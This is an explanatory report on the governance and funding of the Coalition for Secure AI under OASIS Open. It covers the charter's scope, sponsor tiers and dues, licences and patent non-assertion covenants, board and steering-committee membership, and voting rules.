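# How the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is governed and funded

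## What is CoSAI, and what does it mean to be an OASIS Open Project?

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, pronounced "co-sigh") is an industry group that publishes guidance and open-source tools for protecting AI systems against attack. OASIS (2024), the standards body that hosts the group, announced it on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference on national security. Fourteen companies backed it at the start. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal joined at the higher of two sponsorship tiers, and the others were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz.

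CoSAI's founding document, the *OP Charter*, describes developers coping with "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed", and proposes to pool best practices, tools and methods that anyone can use. Most of CoSAI's output so far has been papers. Its review of its second year lists guidance, published between September 2025 and May 2026, on signing machine-learning artifacts (so that users can detect tampering), responding to AI security incidents, the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data), identity and access for AI agents, and dividing responsibility for an AI system's security. CoSAI has also produced software. It keeps its Risk Map, a framework for identifying and mitigating security risks in AI systems, in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub.

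### The host and the Open Project model

CoSAI appears to be a programme inside OASIS Open rather than a legal body of its own. OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) define an Open Project as "a program hosted by OASIS" for developing code, specifications and other material under open licences. OASIS has a separate service for groups that want to set up their own foundation. Much about CoSAI therefore depends on what kind of organisation OASIS is.

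OASIS is a Pennsylvania nonprofit corporation under its *Bylaws*, which limit it to activities that US tax law allows for a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations and business leagues. Nobody connected with OASIS may take a share of its net earnings. Its voting members elect a board of up to eleven directors for two-year terms, and no member organisation may have more than one of its people on the board at a time. The board holds all the corporation's powers except those that the law or the bylaws reserve to the members.

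OASIS began taking proposals for Open Projects in 2018. In its announcement to members, it said sponsors could take their work through the OASIS approval process and then to bodies such as ISO and the ITU, whose standards governments cite in policy and procurement. OASIS presented this route to formal recognition as something an ordinary open-source foundation could not offer. The announcement also set out the arrangement that CoSAI later adopted, in which sponsoring organisations govern a project and anyone may contribute to it.

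Contributing is free. According to OASIS's *Open Projects Handbook*, anyone with a GitHub account can comment on a project's work, report a bug or request a feature without signing anything. Anyone who wants to submit text or code must first sign a Contributor License Agreement, which sets the terms on which others may use the contribution. People contributing on an employer's behalf also need the employer's signature. According to its *Mission and Scope* page, CoSAI opens the role of maintainer (the person who reviews proposed changes to a repository) to people with no tie to any sponsor.

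The Project Governing Board votes on official outputs. Each sponsor may hold a seat on the board, and one more seat goes to a representative of the project's technical committee. A contributor who does not represent a sponsor can therefore write much of a CoSAI paper and still have no vote on whether it becomes official. CoSAI justifies this arrangement by saying that technical participation is free, so the project needs a core of paying organisations to keep it going.

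OASIS staff handle the administration. The senior role belongs to the Open Project Administrator, whom OASIS designates to approve charters, check specifications before a ballot and announce the results. OASIS's *Open Projects Program* page lists more routine services, including handling licence agreements, running mailing lists and ballot tools, and supporting a project's governance and marketing.

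### Which document prevails

Several layers of documents govern CoSAI, and when two conflict, the higher one takes precedence. The OASIS bylaws rank highest, subject to Pennsylvania law. Sponsors accept the bylaws by contract. According to OASIS's *Policies & Guidelines* page, the membership agreement for Open Projects includes by reference the bylaws, the antitrust guidelines and the intellectual property policy.

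The policies that the OASIS board adopts come next, and the most important are the Open Project Rules. The version on OASIS's website dates from 14 June 2022, two years before CoSAI existed. If the board changes the rules, the new version applies to existing projects as soon as the board adopts it, and CoSAI's sponsors cannot veto it. The only exception is a licence agreement that somebody has already signed, which OASIS cannot change without a new signature.

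Some of CoSAI's sponsors do have people on the board that writes these rules. OASIS (2025) announced in July 2025 that its members had elected Jason Clinton of Anthropic and re-elected Jay White of Microsoft. Clinton had also supplied Anthropic's statement of support when CoSAI launched. These seats link OASIS to the project, but they don't give the sponsors control of the board, because each organisation can hold only one seat and the whole OASIS membership votes.

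CoSAI's charter is subordinate to the Open Project Rules, and the documents CoSAI writes for itself are subordinate to the charter. CoSAI (2024) adopted one of these documents, which governs its technical committee and working groups, in August 2024 and revised it in October 2025. It places the technical committee under CoSAI's general governance document and requires the committee's members to follow the Open Project Rules. OASIS can enforce this order. Its *Committee Operations Process* (OASIS, 2022) forbids any committee to adopt standing rules that conflict with board-approved policy and lets the administrator rescind those that do. A standing rule is also unenforceable until the committee has posted it conspicuously in public.

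Under the same policy, the OASIS board may also remove the chair of any committee. It may close a committee by resolution unless the rules for that kind of committee provide otherwise.

OASIS's rules differ on how long a group can go without a chair before OASIS may close it. The general committee policy sets the limit at 120 days, while the Open Project Rules give a governing board 180 days. The OASIS board approved both texts on the same day. The 180-day limit presumably applies to CoSAI because it is the more specific rule, but this is not explicit in either text.

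### How a project comes into being

Under OASIS's rules, an Open Project needs only one sponsor to start, provided that the sponsors' combined dues reach a minimum that the OASIS board sets by resolution. The proposers must also name at least one contributor and send the Open Project Administrator a charter, written in English on OASIS's template. The charter must include a statement of purpose, a scope of work, the number of repositories they want at the start and the licence for each. The administrator checks the proposed name for infringement and replies in writing. OASIS posts a public notice of each project it approves.

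According to the OASIS handbook, the administrator reviews a charter for completeness and compliance, the proposers choose their own technical agenda, and the project launches within five business days of the final submission. The handbook describes no vote of the OASIS membership and no expert review of whether the work is a good idea. CoSAI's status as an OASIS project is therefore evidence that it had sponsors, money and a complete charter, but not that anyone at OASIS judged the founders' plan for AI security to be sound.

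### What the charter covers

The founders wrote a scope that they call "broad by design". It takes in the secure building, integration, deployment and operation of AI systems, with the goal of mitigating security risks specific to such systems. CoSAI's charter gives examples:

- theft of the model itself
- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from
- prompt injection, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions into a model's input
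- membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data
- model inversion and gradient inversion, which infer private information from a model or from the updates made to it in training
- extraction of confidential information from the training data

"Scaled abuse prevention" also appears among the risks, oddly, since it is a defence; the launch announcement has plain "scaled abuse".

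CoSAI excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, the generation of malware or phishing content, and anything else "in the domain of content safety". Roughly, it deals with attacks on AI systems, not with what a model should refuse to produce.

That line is less clear than it looks. One of the three founding workstreams (CoSAI's name for its working groups) helps defenders counter the offensive hacking abilities of AI models, such as writing malware. Preparing a hospital for AI-written malware therefore seems to be in scope, while training a model not to write it seems to be out. But CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* page also lists recommendations for preventing abuse of public language models among the same workstream's deliverables, and it is hard to see how anyone could write those without addressing what the models should refuse.

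The charter's other commitments are modest. The founders promised a preliminary survey paper on each founding workstream by the end of the fourth quarter and a media event by the first quarter of 2025. They also promised to avoid duplicating the work of related bodies and named five, including the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance. Both have since joined CoSAI's technical committee, as has the software security group OWASP.

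One clause keeps the coalition's work separate from any member's internal or proprietary efforts unless that member decides to contribute them. The founders gave Google's Secure AI Framework as an example. Google developed this set of security practices by itself, and it stays outside CoSAI, though Google may donate parts of it "at its discretion". A sponsor can therefore sit on CoSAI's governing board while promoting a rival framework under its own name. Cisco chose to donate Project CodeGuard, which builds security practices into AI coding tools. It released the project as open source in October 2025, and CoSAI announced the donation early in 2026.

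### Why the scope matters

A charter's statement of purpose is only informative, but its scope of work has legal effect. Under OASIS's rules, the scope limits what a project can approve on the standards track, the series of votes and reviews that can turn a draft into an OASIS Standard. CoSAI's governing board therefore could not validly standardise a method of testing models for bias, however large the majority in favour.

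The scope limit does not apply to everything CoSAI publishes. A project may approve material "of any nature" from its repositories as an ordinary release, a lesser status that does not present the material as a standard. So if a CoSAI paper strays into content safety, the scope alone does not prevent its approval as a release. However, the governing board must stay within scope when it adds to the charter's list of deliverables.

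The limit exists because of patents. Each organisation on the governing board promises not to enforce certain patents against people who implement the project's approved specifications, but the promise covers only specifications that were within the charter's scope when they were approved. A company's lawyers can therefore estimate from the scope, before the company joins, roughly how much patent protection it might give up. OASIS made the scope binding after the programme had started, through edits proposed in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

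Nobody should therefore be able to enlarge the scope once companies have signed up, and the rules do not allow it. The governing board may amend the scope only to remove an ambiguity or to narrow it, and even that takes a two-thirds majority with few votes against. An ordinary majority of all eligible voters can change the rest of the charter. No amendment takes effect until the administrator has announced it. OASIS nevertheless assures proposers in its handbook that they will be able to refine their purpose and scope throughout the life of the project. That is poor advice under the current rules, because the only remedy for a scope drafted too narrowly is to start another project with a new charter.

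CoSAI's founders avoided that problem by writing a broad charter. It names no workstream on AI agents, but CoSAI could add one later because agents are plainly AI systems that somebody builds and deploys. The exclusions may also be slightly flexible. The founders wrote that the project "does not envision" those topics as in scope, which is softer than a prohibition, so a governing board that wanted to allow a borderline topic could present the change as removing an ambiguity. It is unclear how much of this OASIS would accept.

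### What OASIS keeps in its own hands

OASIS leaves technical decisions to the project but controls where the project keeps its records. Under OASIS's rules, a project must keep its contributions, comments, decisions and discussions on public tools that OASIS designates, and it may not conduct official business anywhere else. Mailing lists have public archives. After each meeting of the governing board or the technical committee, someone must publicly post a note of the outcome. The note can be short, so it may not explain why a decision was made.

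OASIS also promises permanently not to obstruct free access to anything that people contribute to a project's repositories. Maintainers can mark material as superseded, but no one may delete it, and the repositories stay open even if the project closes. A company that donates its framework to CoSAI cannot later withdraw it. But OASIS does not promise to exist forever, to keep a website running, or to retain material that the law requires it to remove.

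OASIS controls project names more tightly than content. A project may use a trademark only if OASIS owns it or the OASIS board has approved its use, and according to the handbook, proposers should transfer any existing marks to OASIS. If OASIS owns the CoSAI name, as that policy implies, sponsors who split from OASIS could copy all the papers and code under the open licences but would need a different name.

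OASIS also handles appeals, on narrow grounds. A governing board member or contributor can appeal to the administrator if the organisers arranged a meeting or decision to shut people out. Anyone who objects to the administrator's own actions can use the OASIS appeals process for technical committees. The Open Project Rules provide no appeal on the ground that a governing board's decision was technically wrong.

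## What do sponsors pay, and what licences and patent promises do they accept?

A sponsor that wants a vote on CoSAI's governing board has to pay annual dues and sign a licence agreement that includes promises about its patents. The dues come from a standard price list that OASIS uses for all its Open Projects. CoSAI's *Join Us* page gave these rates in August 2026:

| Tier | Type of organisation | Annual dues |
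|---|---|---|
| Premier Sponsor | Any | $70,000 |
| General Sponsor | 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| General Sponsor | 500 to 1,999 employees | $19,000 |
| General Sponsor | 100 to 499 employees | $12,500 |
| General Sponsor | 10 to 99 employees | $6,300 |
| General Sponsor | Fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
| General Sponsor | Nonprofit trade association, academic institution, local government agency, or national government agency from a developing economy | $1,300 |

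Charities that are neither academic nor trade associations, and national agencies from rich countries, apparently pay by headcount rather than qualifying for the lowest rate.

### What each tier gets

The two tiers carry mostly the same rights. A sponsor in either tier may hold one voting seat on the governing board, help decide which CoSAI documents go forward as standards, vote on proposed standards from every other OASIS project, and nominate candidates for election to the OASIS board. In September 2025, OASIS Open's *Board of Directors* page listed directors from Anthropic, Microsoft, EY and NVIDIA, which gave CoSAI's sponsors four of the nine seats.

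Premier Sponsors get more publicity than General Sponsors and some say over how their dues are spent. According to OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project* page, OASIS issues a dedicated press release for each new Premier Sponsor, while a General Sponsor gets help writing its own. Premier Sponsors' logos also get featured placement. A Premier Sponsor may direct up to $20,000 of its dues to an extra service or activity of its choice if the governing board agrees. It must use the money within its current sponsorship year, because OASIS doesn't carry over or refund the balance.

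A company with more than 2,000 employees therefore pays $38,500 extra for the higher tier and can direct how about half of that is spent. A start-up with nine employees pays $67,400 extra. Premier Sponsors also get one benefit that the price lists leave out. Each Premier Sponsor and each Founding Sponsor may name one person to the technical committee, according to *TSC WS GOVERNANCE*, CoSAI's document for that committee and the workstreams.

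The dues fund OASIS staff's administrative work for the project and, according to CoSAI, community support, outreach and events. OASIS Open offers a higher level of service, called "Plus", to projects with more than $120,000 in total sponsorship, which two Premier Sponsors would be enough to reach. Under OASIS's handbook for Open Projects, a governing board may also charge its sponsors additional fees to hire consultants or staff or to host events, but CoSAI's price list shows no such charge.

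### How much CoSAI raises

Duke University and Microsoft each have a seat and one vote on CoSAI's governing board. At list price, Microsoft pays $70,000 and Duke pays $1,300.

In November 2026, CoSAI's *Leadership Team* page showed representatives of nine Premier Sponsors, whose dues at list price total $630,000 a year. The page also showed at least seven General Sponsors with far more than 2,000 employees: Amazon, Cisco, Huawei, Intel, Lenovo, Red Hat and Thomson Reuters. Their dues would add $220,500, for a total of roughly $850,000 a year before counting smaller sponsors.

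This estimate uses list prices, and the real figure could be lower. OASIS Open has described the $20,000 that Premier Sponsors can direct as "less any discounts that may apply", so some may pay less than $70,000.

CoSAI does not appear to have a public budget or public accounts. OASIS files Form 990, the annual return that the US tax authority requires of most nonprofits, but the available figures cover the whole organisation. ProPublica's *Oasis Open* page, part of a database of these returns, lists revenue of $4.63 million, expenses of $4.22 million and assets of $3.54 million for 2024.

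CoSAI dues may explain part of OASIS's recent revenue growth. Civic Intelligence, a site that compiles figures from the returns, puts OASIS's revenue at $3.30 million in 2023, when it ran a deficit of about $616,000. In 2024, the year CoSAI launched, revenue rose by 40% and OASIS had a surplus of about $416,000. Ten Premier Sponsors had joined CoSAI by September 2024. Their first-year dues would total $700,000 at list price, about half of the increase in revenue. But the totals do not separate CoSAI from OASIS's other work, and OASIS may have counted part of those dues as income for 2025.

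### Changes among the Premier Sponsors

The Premier tier began with the six founding companies, including Intel, that OASIS announced in July 2024. EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro and Zscaler joined them two months later, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024).

The Premier Sponsor tier was largest in June 2025, when Palo Alto Networks and Snyk joined. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025) listed eleven Premier Sponsors, no longer including Intel. Meta joined on 3 February 2026. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) listed ten, no longer including Palo Alto Networks or Protect AI.

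The nine Premier Sponsors on the November 2026 leadership page were EY, Google, Humana, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal and Trend Micro. Humana, a health insurer, was new. Snyk and Zscaler had no representative, and CoSAI listed Intel's representative among the ordinary members.

Intel has most likely moved down a tier, which would save it $38,500 a year. The other absences are harder to explain, because a sponsor does not have to fill its seat on the governing board, and a company might be missing for a few weeks after its representative changes jobs. CoSAI's home page, *Making AI Systems Secure for All*, still carried an endorsement from Zscaler in August 2026, but this is weak evidence that Zscaler stayed, because the company gave the same statement when it joined in 2024.

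It is also unclear why Palo Alto Networks was missing from the list less than eight months after OASIS announced its arrival in June 2025. Sponsors pay for a full year and get no refund if they leave early. The company may have signed up well before the announcement, or OASIS may have left it out by mistake.

Five of the six founding Premier Sponsors were still at that level in November 2026. But of the five security-product specialists that joined the tier later, only Trend Micro still had a Premier representative.

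### The membership agreement

Each sponsor signs OASIS Open's standard contract, the *OASIS Membership Agreement* for Open Projects, which dates from January 2021 and which OASIS does not negotiate with individual sponsors. Membership starts when both parties have signed. Both must confirm renewal in writing on each anniversary, so if a sponsor does nothing, its membership should lapse and it should not owe another year's dues.

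A sponsor can leave at any time for any reason, but OASIS can end a membership only for cause or nonpayment. In either case, OASIS refunds nothing and the sponsor still owes any unpaid dues. A sponsor must tell OASIS if it no longer qualifies for its rate, for example when a start-up hires its tenth employee. The contract caps the damages either party can owe the other at one year's dues, which is $1,300 for a university.

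OASIS promises at least 30 days' notice before it changes its bylaws or antitrust policy in a way that materially impairs a sponsor's rights, so that the sponsor can withdraw first. The promise does not mention the Open Project Rules, although those rules have more effect on what a CoSAI sponsor can do day to day.

To take a seat on the governing board and vote, a sponsor must pay dues and sign an Entity Contributor License Agreement (Entity CLA), the contract that covers contributions by its employees. If an organisation declines to sign, OASIS Open still recognises it as a sponsor but does not list it as having made any licence commitments. A company could therefore pay $70,000 for the publicity without committing any of its patents, but it would have no vote, and its employees could not submit text or code on its behalf.

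OASIS says it wants the signature before a sponsor's representative attends their first board meeting, because even spoken contributions need to come under the project's open licence.

### Sponsors' support for other groups

The membership agreement contains no exclusivity clause, so CoSAI's sponsors can start or join other alliances. NVIDIA, a Premier Sponsor since CoSAI's launch, started a separate Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need AI models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. NVIDIA credited two efforts at the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, as the basis for the alliance and did not mention CoSAI.

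Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 companies at the alliance's launch and noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent. Eight days after the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported more than 120 members. NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

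Eleven organisations appear on both NVIDIA's list of partners, as of October 2026, and CoSAI's leadership page, as of November 2026. Four are Premier Sponsors: IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Trend Micro (under its TrendAI brand). The other seven are Amazon, Cisco, Cohere, Intel, Lenovo, Red Hat and Zenity. The remaining Premier Sponsors (EY, Google, Humana, Meta and PayPal) are not on NVIDIA's list, and neither are Anthropic and OpenAI.

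Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Zscaler also joined the alliance, but there is little evidence that they left CoSAI to do so. Palo Alto Networks disappeared from CoSAI's list months before the alliance existed, and the eleven organisations that back both groups evidently see no conflict.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a joint effort to fix and disclose vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. Its supporters include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which stayed out of NVIDIA's alliance, as well as IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA. For many of these companies, sponsoring CoSAI is thus one of several commitments, and a small one at $70,000 or less.

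### The licences

In its charter, CoSAI (2024) chose the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC-BY 4.0) for documents and data, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell them if they credit the source. For source code and AI models it chose the Apache License 2.0, which gives similar freedom and requires people who pass the code on to keep its legal notices. The project assigns a licence to each repository when creating it. Under OASIS rules, the governing board may introduce another licence from an approved list, but only by a two-thirds vote with few votes against.

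Under the Apache licence, anyone who contributes code also gives its users a licence to any of the contributor's patents that the contribution would infringe. The Creative Commons licence expressly excludes patents, so a company could in principle contribute a patented security method to a CoSAI paper, let everyone copy the text, and then sue those who used the method. This matters because CoSAI mostly publishes papers.

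An individual's Contributor License Agreement (CLA) covers every Open Project, but an organisation must sign a separate Entity CLA for each. OASIS Open's published Entity CLA applies to everything the organisation's representatives submit, "now and in the future". The organisation licenses each contribution on the repository's terms, and separately gives OASIS a permanent, irrevocable, royalty-free copyright licence. It also declares that it has the right to grant these licences. The organisation still owns its work and can use it elsewhere, including in products it sells.

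### The patent promises

The CLA also contains the patent promise, which OASIS calls a non-assertion covenant. It fills part of the gap that the Creative Commons licence leaves. The covenant protects people who implement a Project Specification, a technical document that the governing board has approved by the same two-thirds vote. It covers only patents that an implementer cannot avoid infringing, so an owner can still enforce a patent if there is a way to follow the specification without infringing it.

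Under OASIS rules, an organisation's patent promise depends on whether it sits on the governing board. A contributor's promise covers only its own contribution, to the extent that it ends up in an approved specification. A board member's promise covers the whole of any specification approved within scope, no matter who wrote it. But it protects only products that comply with all the mandatory parts of the specification, a limit that the contributor's promise doesn't have.

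Companies on CoSAI's governing board give up more of their right to enforce patents than ordinary contributors do. Suppose a company owns a patent on a way of detecting tampering with an AI model, and CoSAI approves a specification that requires this method, to which the company contributed only a glossary. If the company is an ordinary contributor, it can still sue people who implement the method. If it has a board seat, it cannot sue those who comply with the specification, even if it voted against approval.

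The Open Project Rules word the covenant more clearly and broadly than the Entity CLA's summary does. The summary describes some of the covenant's terms as applying only "if the contribution is made by a member" of the governing board, which could suggest that board members, too, make promises only about their own contributions. But the CLA adopts the covenant as the rules set it out, so a company's lawyers would be wise to go by the rules.

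A company can limit its commitments by leaving the governing board. It then remains committed only for specification drafts that the board approved more than seven calendar days before the company left. The board's approval of a draft comes before final approval of the specification.

If the board approves a draft on 10 March, a company that resigns on 5 March or 14 March has no patent obligation for it as a board member. On a literal reading, 17 March is also early enough, because exactly seven days is not "more than" seven. A company that resigns on 20 March remains bound by its patent promise, which also covers later maintenance updates of the specification.

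The rules do not settle whether the company's continuing promise covers important new material that the board adds between the draft and the final version, after the company has left. They tie the promise to the draft, which suggests that it does not cover the new material.

The board must give contributors at least fourteen days' notice before it starts to vote on a draft. Together with the seven days, this gives a company at least three weeks to check its patents and resign. A company that gives up its seat can remain a sponsor, but its promise covering its own contributions still applies.

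A company may also suspend or revoke its promise to anyone who claims that its contribution, or the work it contributed to, infringes a patent, even if they make the claim only in a letter and not in court.

Readers of a paper that the governing board approves only as an ordinary release get the Creative Commons licence but no patent promise, even from the companies that wrote it. The covenants also cannot bind a patent owner that has neither contributed to CoSAI nor joined its board. In a notice on every repository, OASIS asks anyone who knows of such a patent to report it, but OASIS does not promise to look for these patents or to judge whether a claim is valid.

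## Who sits on the two governing bodies, and how are votes shared?

Every sponsor can have one vote on the Project Governing Board (PGB), whatever dues it pays. But most seats on the Technical Steering Committee (TSC), which advises the PGB and oversees the workstreams, go to Premier Sponsors and the companies that founded CoSAI.

### The Project Governing Board

CoSAI advertises the PGB to prospective sponsors as "one-org/one-vote", though the TSC's expert representative also has a vote. A sponsor's seat belongs to the organisation, which can change its representative by writing to the OASIS administrator.

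Sponsors' representatives hold very different jobs. Anthropic's is its chief information security officer, HackerOne's is its chief marketing officer, and the Technical University of Munich's is a doctoral researcher.

The PGB may consult the TSC on any question, but OASIS forbids the PGB to delegate certain decisions. Only the PGB can elect or remove its own chairs, approve releases and specifications, or submit a specification for approval as an OASIS Standard or to an outside standards body. The TSC can therefore recommend a paper but cannot make it official. The PGB also decides which workstreams exist.

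### Who holds the seats

In November 2026, CoSAI listed 44 organisations on the PGB and named a representative for all of them except Cranium, a security company. Sorted roughly by main business, they were:

| Type | Seats | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 10 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Huawei, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| Security and AI oversight vendors | 18 | Adversa AI, Alice, CompFly AI, Cranium, EQTY Lab, HackerOne, Harden, Highflame, Irregular, Operant AI, Pi, Pretxt, QuilrAI, SailPoint, Sovereign AI Security Labs, Trend Micro, TuxCare, Zenity |
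| Other companies | 10 | Cisco, EY, GenLab, Humana, Intel, Lenovo, PayPal, Red Hat, Thomson Reuters, VE3 |
| Universities and nonprofits | 6 | Ben-Gurion University, CyberPeace, Duke University, Fraunhofer AISEC, Technical University of Munich, University of Quebec in Outaouais |

Some of these placements are debatable. Cisco sells a lot of security products, for example, and so do Google and Microsoft.

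CoSAI describes itself as multi-stakeholder, which is true in the sense that the PGB includes companies that build AI models, companies that sell protection for them, and companies such as Humana and PayPal that mainly need to use AI safely. The PGB's members come from several countries, including Canada, China, Germany, India and Israel.

But companies hold 38 of the 44 seats, or 86%. Universities and nonprofits hold the other six. Five of these are teaching or research institutions, and the sixth, the online-safety group CyberPeace, is the only civil-society organisation. No government agency has a seat, although CoSAI offers some agencies its lowest rate. In internet governance, "multi-stakeholder" usually means governments, businesses and civil society all take part in decisions. CoSAI's PGB is much closer to an industry association with some academic members.

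Security vendors are the biggest group, outnumbering the large AI developers. Many are young companies, and ten of the eighteen sent a founder or co-founder. They know the subject well but also have a commercial interest in it. For example, a CoSAI paper that recommends monitoring AI agents is good for a company that sells monitoring.

The Open Project Rules allot one vote per sponsor, with no exception for a parent and its subsidiary. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, and each has a seat, so one corporate group has two of the 44 votes. Two votes rarely decide anything on a board this size, but shared ownership would matter more if sponsors started buying each other.

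Nearly every sponsor seems to take its seat on the PGB. OASIS Open counted 45 partner organisations in June 2025, and OASIS (2026) reported "more than 40" in February 2026, which is close to the size of the PGB. An earlier version of CoSAI's leadership page also listed Dell, but by November it no longer did.

CoSAI did not identify anyone on the November page as the TSC's representative, who would be the 45th voter. Either the seat was vacant or CoSAI left its holder off the page.

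### The Technical Steering Committee

Under CoSAI's governance document for the TSC, Premier and Founding Sponsors should name subject-matter experts as members, each of whom may have one alternate. The PGB also appoints at least two members from outside the sponsors, with a limit of one per workstream. The document still lists three workstreams, but CoSAI listed four on GitHub in July 2026, which would allow four non-sponsor members.

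A General Sponsor that joined after the launch gets no TSC seat. CoSAI's list of membership benefits is a little misleading here, because it includes the ability to "appoint members" to the TSC. For most prospective members, this can only mean taking part in the PGB's choice of non-sponsor members.

Sixteen of the 44 organisations on the PGB have a right to a TSC seat. Nine are Premier Sponsors. The other seven are founders in the lower tier: Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, Intel and OpenAI. (The remaining two founders, Chainguard and Wiz, are no longer on the PGB page.)

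This changes the balance between the groups considerably. Nine of the sixteen organizations with a right to a seat are AI developers, and Huawei is the only AI developer on the PGB without that right. Only one of the eighteen security vendors, Trend Micro, has it, and none of the universities and nonprofits do.

Oddly, the rule seems to exclude experts at the other 28 sponsors. The PGB could appoint a specialist from a university that pays nothing, but apparently not one from Duke, which is a sponsor. The AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP presumably hold non-sponsor seats, since they are on the TSC but not the PGB.

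It is unclear who could change these rules. CoSAI's document allows the PGB to adjust how the TSC fills its seats and requires it to review the question every year. But any substantive change to the document's text needs a majority of the TSC and then of the PGB. If the PGB can act alone, the 28 sponsors without a TSC seat have more than enough votes to give themselves one. If the TSC must agree first, the sponsors that benefit from the present arrangement can block the change. The Open Project Rules suggest that the PGB can act alone, because they leave the membership of a TSC to the PGB's resolution.

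### Attendance

A TSC member loses the right to vote after missing two meetings in a row without sending an alternate or warning the chair. CoSAI then tells the sponsor's PGB representative. To get the vote back, the member must ask for it, and then either the member or the alternate must attend two consecutive meetings. CoSAI makes an exception for people whose time zone makes the meetings difficult to attend, if they tell the chairs and OASIS staff.

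The rule makes it easier for the TSC to act. If sponsors and outsiders filled every seat, the TSC would have about 20 members, and a majority of all eligible voters would be 11. If five members lost their votes through absence, the majority would fall to 8.

A PGB may adopt a similar attendance rule, but it must then also adopt provisions for leaves of absence and for members who prefer not to vote. It is unclear whether CoSAI's PGB has done this. If it hasn't, sponsors that never attend still count towards the total when a decision needs a majority of all eligible voters.

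### The chairs

The PGB elects one or two of its members as chairs by a majority of all eligible voters, and can remove them by the same majority. The chairs call meetings, run the decision process and deal with OASIS staff. Under the committee policy OASIS adopted in August 2024, a PGB chair must be an employee or representative of a sponsor, so the TSC's representative can be chair only if a sponsor also employs or appoints them.

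In July 2026, CoSAI's GitHub page listed David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the PGB. By November, Amanda Walker had taken over Google's seat, and CoSAI marked only Santos as a co-chair. The PGB has to elect its chairs, so Walker did not inherit LaBianca's position with the seat. The second co-chair post was probably vacant, though the PGB may have filled it before CoSAI updated the page.

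CoSAI doesn't have to fill the vacancy, since one chair is enough. Under OASIS's committee policy, the remaining chair alone decides whether to fill it, so the decision would be up to Santos. The risk in having one chair is that, if he left, the PGB could do nothing except choose a successor.

The TSC's members elect at least two co-chairs. OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) announced the election of J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic in October 2024, and both were still co-chairs in July 2026. The TSC must elect or reconfirm its co-chairs every two years, which made a vote due in October 2026, but co-chairs stay in office until they resign or lose an election. The PGB may remove a co-chair at any time.

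All four came from Founding Sponsors. Two of those companies, Cisco and Anthropic, are in the lower tier, so being a founder seems to have mattered more than paying the higher rate.

### The safeguard against double votes

OASIS's rules alone would let the TSC choose any of its members to represent it on the PGB. If it chose Srinivasan, Anthropic would have two PGB votes, one through her and one through its own representative, Jason Clinton. CoSAI prevents this by requiring the TSC to choose someone who holds a non-sponsor seat. It also bars any legal entity from holding more than one voting seat on the TSC.

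The safeguard prevents Rao, who is IBM's representative on the PGB and a co-chair of the TSC, from also being the TSC's representative on the PGB, so he can never cast two votes in the same PGB ballot. He can still vote on a paper in the TSC and then take part in the PGB's decision on it. CoSAI's document allows this because it says only that a sponsor's TSC member "may be different from" its PGB member.

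It makes little difference whether a company fills its two seats with one person or two. IBM would still have a say at both stages if someone else took one of Rao's seats. The other fifteen sponsors entitled to a TSC seat also have a say at both stages, while Zenity and Duke have one only at the second, when much of the argument may be over.

The safeguard also guarantees one PGB vote to someone from outside the sponsors. But the PGB appoints the TSC's non-sponsor members, so the sponsors decide which outsiders are eligible.

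### How the votes work

Most decisions are made without a vote. CoSAI encourages the TSC and the workstreams to use lazy consensus, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects within a stated time. Anyone making a major change to a workstream's document, for example, should announce it and allow at least seven working days for comments. OASIS's *Governance*, a template for Open Projects, justifies lazy consensus in a TSC on the principle that "those who show up and do the work make the decisions". It recommends the same method for a PGB wherever the rules do not require a formal vote.

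That is efficient, but it favours organisations that can pay somebody to follow the discussion. A volunteer who misses a week of messages may find that a proposal has passed.

When there is a formal vote, one of three thresholds applies. OASIS (2020) defines them as follows:

- **Simple Majority Vote:** more people vote yes than no.
- **Full Majority Vote:** more than half of all eligible voters vote yes.
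- **Special Majority Vote:** at least two thirds of all eligible voters vote yes, and no more than a quarter vote no.

In its handbook for technical committees, OASIS adds that it does not count abstentions. Abstaining still makes a proposal harder to pass when it needs a Full or Special Majority, because the threshold depends on the number of people who could have voted.

Suppose that a PGB has 40 eligible voters. A Full Majority then needs 21 yes votes. A Special Majority needs 27 yes votes and allows at most 10 no votes. Some possible results:

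| Yes | No | Not voting | Simple Majority | Full Majority | Special Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 20 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 21 | 19 | 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 27 | 9 | 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 26 | 9 | 5 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 29 | 11 | 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

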